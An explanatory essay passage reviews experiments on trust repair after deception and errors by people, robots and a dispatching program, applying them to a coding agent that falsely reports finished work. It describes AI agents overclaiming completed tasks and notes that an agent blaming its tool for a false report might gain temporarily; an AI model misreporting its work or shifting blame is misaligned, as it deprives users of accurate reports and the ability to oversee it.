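The clearest test of lasting damage comes from research on people. In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) had 262 people play seven rounds of a money game, each with what they thought was a single partner. In every round, participants received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If they passed it, it tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to send back. The researchers scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the last five. Participants who kept their money still learned what the partner would have returned.

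Half the participants received a note from the partner before each of the first two rounds, falsely promising to return $12, and the other half received no such notes. Before the third round, the partner sent a promise to return $9 every time, an apology, both, or nothing. All participants faced the same selfish choices followed by the same fair ones, whether or not the partner had lied to them.

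Schweitzer and colleagues described the recovery with a curve. For rounds three to six, the log-odds that a person passes the money (a rescaled probability) are

$$a_i + A - B\,e^{-\delta(r-3)},$$

where $r$ is the round and $a_i$ is person $i$'s general readiness to trust. $A$ is the level that trust approaches in the long run, $A-B$ is its level in round three, just after the selfish rounds, and $\delta$ is the speed of recovery. The starting level, the speed and the final level can all vary separately, so two groups can start equally low and end far apart.

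Among participants who received no message before round three, those who had heard the lies were just as likely to pass in that round as those who had not, according to the fitted curves. A gap appeared only later, so an experiment that stopped at round three would have found both groups equally distrustful. The gap was 15 percentage points in round four, which could be due to chance, 30 in round five and 36 in round six.

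The deceived group's trust had fallen further to reach that point, because the lies had worked at first. In round two, its members were 35 percentage points more likely to pass than the others.

The table shows how often people passed money in rounds three to six, calculated from the average earnings Schweitzer and colleagues report. It also shows their average rating of the partner's trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability after the last round, on a seven-point scale.

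| Message before round three | Passed, no lie | Passed, after lies | Final rating, no lie | Final rating, after lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 36% | 3.48 | 2.21 |
| Promise | 85% | 47% | 4.77 | 2.65 |
| Apology | 62% | 39% | 3.99 | 2.31 |
| Promise and apology | 79% | 50% | 4.85 | 2.64 |

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception. They base "never" on a curve that projects a permanent gap of 37 points from four rounds of play. They observed only that the gap had not begun to close by the sixth round of a 90-minute session.

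The lies may also have slowed the recovery by causing bigger losses. In the groups without a later message, people who had heard the lies passed their money 71% of the time in the first two rounds, compared with 45% for the others, so they more often ended up with nothing. A user who relies on a false "all 15 files are done" also risks a bigger loss. Schweitzer and colleagues found that people who had passed early, and so had lost money, recovered their trust faster. But those people were probably more trusting to begin with, so the losses may still have slowed their recovery.

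The partner in the experiment lied about future actions, whereas an agent that overclaims misreports what it has already done. Knowledge at Wharton illustrates the research with an example closer to an overclaim, in which a friend either forgets to return a rented DVD or tells you he has returned it and you then see it on top of his television. But the experiment's honest group faced a partner who was silent and selfish, not one who admitted a mistake. The results therefore show that a lie slows recovery from selfish treatment. Trust might recover differently after an agent misses a file.

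The game also made trust easier to recover than it often is in real life, because participants couldn't leave and saw the partner's fair choices even when they kept their money. A user who drops an agent after one false report never sees its later work. However, many of the experienced users in Mittal and colleagues' survey were ready to delegate again.

### The same fall followed by different recoveries

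Two experiments with machines separate the first fall in trust from the recovery even more clearly. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had 44 students walk through a virtual war zone behind a guide that could detect explosives. Half the students followed a robot, and half followed a human soldier. Partway through, a bomb went off a few metres ahead. The guide later gave one of two explanations: its sensor had been too weak to detect the bomb (error), or it had taken the quickest route despite the risk because the team was losing time (choice). Every student did two missions and heard a different explanation in each.

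| Average rating out of 5 | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The students gave the second set of ratings before they knew why the guide had led them towards a bomb, so trust fell by about the same amount in both versions. After hearing about the weak sensor, they rated the guide's benevolence and integrity almost as highly as at the start. After hearing about the deliberate risk, they lowered their rating of its benevolence further, while their rating of its integrity barely changed. Ratings of its ability partly recovered in both versions. The results were similar for the robot and the human.

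The fifteenth file could produce a similar split. If the log suggests that the agent chose to skip the file to finish sooner, the user's trust may stay low, even though the damage is the same as when a tool misleads the agent into an error. Some of the students in Kox and colleagues' study distinguished the guide from its sensor and blamed only the sensor.

The guide in the choice version violated benevolence more clearly than integrity. It put the mission ahead of the student's safety, but it may have been following a principle, and it was candid about its reasons. Conversely, a robot that comforts an Alzheimer's patient with a lie is benevolent but dishonest. An overclaim is primarily a breach of honesty, so the slow recovery in the choice version is only indirect evidence about how trust recovers after an overclaim.

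The Utrecht University thesis *Trust and moral trade-offs in human-robot teams (HRTs)* (Hennekens, 2022) also found that trust recovered more easily after a competence violation than after a benevolence violation. Hennekens also co-wrote the later article, and the designs match so closely that the two probably report the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as two findings. Each mission took about 12 minutes, and students gave their last ratings only shortly after the explanation. They were not reliably more willing to take the guide on another mission after an error (3.0 out of 5) than after a choice (2.5).

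*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) followed trust for longer after the violation. Its 38 participants played a firefighting game of about 20 minutes with a robot teammate and rated their trust in the robot nine times on a scale from 1 to 10. Halfway through the game, the robot refused to help for 30 seconds. It told half the players only that it was busy, and the others that it had to help someone out of the building first.

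Trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 among players who heard no reason and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who did. By the end of the game it had recovered to 6.21 in the first group and to 7.89, almost its earlier level, in the second. The explanation barely reduced the initial fall but seems to have shortened the loss of trust. However, average scores on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game fell by similar amounts, 6.35 points without a reason and 5.79 with one. The benefit of explaining may therefore be smaller than answers to the repeated single question suggest.

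Overall trust can also recover while one part of it does not. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), moral trust fell reliably after a robot violated trust, but performance trust did not. Overall trust then rose after an attempt at repair. The analysis included only 14 people.

### Three errors in a warehouse

Attempts at repair can also fail to fully restore trust after plain errors. *Robot* (2023), from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. Depending on the group, the robot responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise, and none of these fully restored its trustworthiness.

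In the task used in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023), a robot in a virtual warehouse picks ten boxes one at a time, and the participant checks each serial number against a screen. A wrong box wastes time and can cost the team points. Although the robot's only errors were picking wrong boxes, ratings of its integrity fell along with ratings of its ability, and neither had fully recovered by the end. Denial was consistently the least effective way to repair trust.

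The experiment doesn't establish that the third error is the limit, because people rated the robot's trustworthiness only once. In a related experiment that Esterwood summarises, repairs made a reliable difference to trust only after the second of three errors, which doesn't fit well with the idea that each repair works slightly less well than the last. Webb and colleagues also point out that the errors came so close together that trust may not have had time to recover. A user whose agent makes three mistakes in three months has far more good work to weigh against them.

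Esterwood and Robert ran a further study in which 400 participants spent 15 to 25 minutes on the same kind of task. Apologies worked better when people saw the robot as capable of emotion, according to the summary in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026). If so, "I'm sorry" from a coding agent will do little for a user who thinks it has no feelings.

### A dispatching program that apologised or denied fault

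In *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions*, Quinn (2018) adapted the accountant experiment to a computer program called TED. Participants played a taxi driver choosing customers with help from TED, which failed in 40 of every 200 trials. In one block of trials, TED failed through incompetence, for example by miscalculating a route. In the other, its priorities conflicted with the driver's, as when it gave a customer to a better-rated taxi to improve the company's reputation. After each failure, TED apologised to some participants and denied fault to the others.

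The 65 people in the analysis rated their trust in TED from 0 to 100 after each block. When TED apologized, trust averaged 69.7 after competence failures and 61.6 after integrity failures. When TED denied the failure, trust averaged 66.8 after competence failures and 71.2 after integrity failures, a difference that could be due to chance. The result for apologies matches the one for the accountant, but the advantage of denying an integrity violation did not reliably appear with TED.

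The apology for giving the customer to someone else worked badly, perhaps because it confirmed that the program had done so on purpose. One of TED's denials blamed the company for requiring it to send a different taxi, and none claimed that nothing had happened. People who heard denials blamed circumstances more (5.40 out of 7, compared with 4.00). An agent that blames its tool for a false report might benefit in the same way, at least until the user reads the log.

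Quinn measured perceptions of competence and integrity in only the first 20 participants, and found no reliable sign that the integrity failures made TED seem less principled. Participants may have seen TED as a badly designed program in both blocks. The study also had no group in which TED said nothing and no trust rating before the failures, so it compares the two responses but doesn't show that either repaired trust. Each trial lasted at most ten seconds, so each rating covers no more than about half an hour of use.

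### Why another statement may not help

Apologies, denials, explanations and promises are all statements by the party that failed. After an ordinary mistake, a user can doubt an agent's skill and still believe what it says about the mistake. After an overclaim, the user has reason to doubt the agent's statements, including those meant to repair trust.

Bayes' rule shows how much a statement can lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent now reports that it has updated the fifteenth file, and that the user would otherwise put the chance of this at 50%. The user expects the agent to report an update 98% of the time when it has made one. Before the overclaim, the user thought it would wrongly report one 10% of the time, so the report would have raised the user's belief to

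$$\frac{0.98}{0.98+0.10}\approx 91\%.$$

If the user now thinks the agent would report an update 60% of the time when it hadn't made one, the same words raise the user's belief that the file was updated only to 62%. If the user instead runs a test that an updated file passes 99% of the time and an unchanged one 5% of the time, a pass raises that belief to 95%, whatever the user thinks of the agent. But if the agent runs the test and reports the pass, the user is again relying on the agent's word.

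The money game supports this reasoning. The partner's promise to return $9 every time raised passing in round three by 58 percentage points among people who had not heard the earlier lies, but by only about 7 points among those who had. The apology made no reliable difference to either group. Schweitzer and colleagues note that it expressed regret for taking so much money but did not mention the lies, so a more specific apology might have worked better. But when a robot lied about police on the road, the apology that did not mention the lie seems to have preserved trust best.

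An explanation can help restore trust even when the listener can't check it. The players in Webb and colleagues' game regained their trust in the robot even though they could not see anyone leaving the building. But that robot had refused to help and had never been caught in a false statement, so the players had less reason to doubt its explanation than a user has after discovering an overclaim.

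### Evidence, compensation and a changed system

Evidence that the user can check doesn't depend on the agent's reputation. For the fifteenth file, this could be a list of the lines that changed or a test that the user can run with one command. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) offers some support from construction-style tasks. The study measured people's trust in a robot at the start and then after a success, a scripted failure, an apology and a short reflection. After the apology, ratings of the robot's communication recovered strongly, but ratings of its competence recovered only partly and ratings of its decision-making only modestly.

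The study concludes that an apology is not enough when credibility depends on the work. In tasks where the robot supplied information, better repair was associated with transparency and evidence, so the study suggests providing photographs of the workspace, a confidence score and a way for users to verify results. This association is only a correlation. Testing whether evidence improves repair would require an experiment in which one group receives an apology alone and another receives the same apology with evidence, and the study leaves comparisons between repair strategies to future work. A confidence score is also weaker evidence than a photograph, because it is another statement by the machine.

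A user can find out whether one file is finished by checking it and still be no more willing to rely on the next report. Trust in later reports returns only as the user checks reports and finds them honest. In the earlier invented example, the suspicion of dishonesty fell back below its starting point only after nine honest reports. A user who checks one report in four would need 36 jobs to check nine, far more than any of these experiments followed.

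Compensation can be informative because it requires giving up money or time, as with a refund or an afternoon of free repair work, whereas a dishonest party can apologise as easily as an honest one. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a study by Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan in which offers of penance helped to restore cooperation between people. Compensation also worked best in the Utrecht coin game, although the robot only promised it and never delivered. That result is hard to reconcile with research summarised in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. With a commercial agent, the refund would come from the company, so it might repair trust in the company but leave the user just as doubtful about the agent's reports.

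The strongest evidence that changed behaviour repairs trust comes from the people in the money game who had not heard the lies. A promise sped up their recovery, but by round six those who had seen only fair returns were passing almost as often as those who had also received a promise. The remaining difference of 7 points could be due to chance. Among people who had heard the lies, fair behaviour also raised trust, but more slowly and, within the session, by less.

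A developer can make an agent overclaim less. The required status line that Sethi and colleagues tested reduced overclaiming in answers after a tool failure, but that result does not show that users would trust the model again. If the developer only announces the change, users have to trust that claim too. They have better evidence if the new version can't mark a file as done until a test has passed and they can open the result.

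Users can also test for themselves whether the agent has changed by giving it an impossible job, such as updating a file that doesn't exist. Suppose the old version would falsely report success on such jobs 60% of the time and a repaired version 5%. A user who starts out 50% sure that the agent has been repaired would be 70% sure after one honest admission of failure and 93% sure after three in a row.
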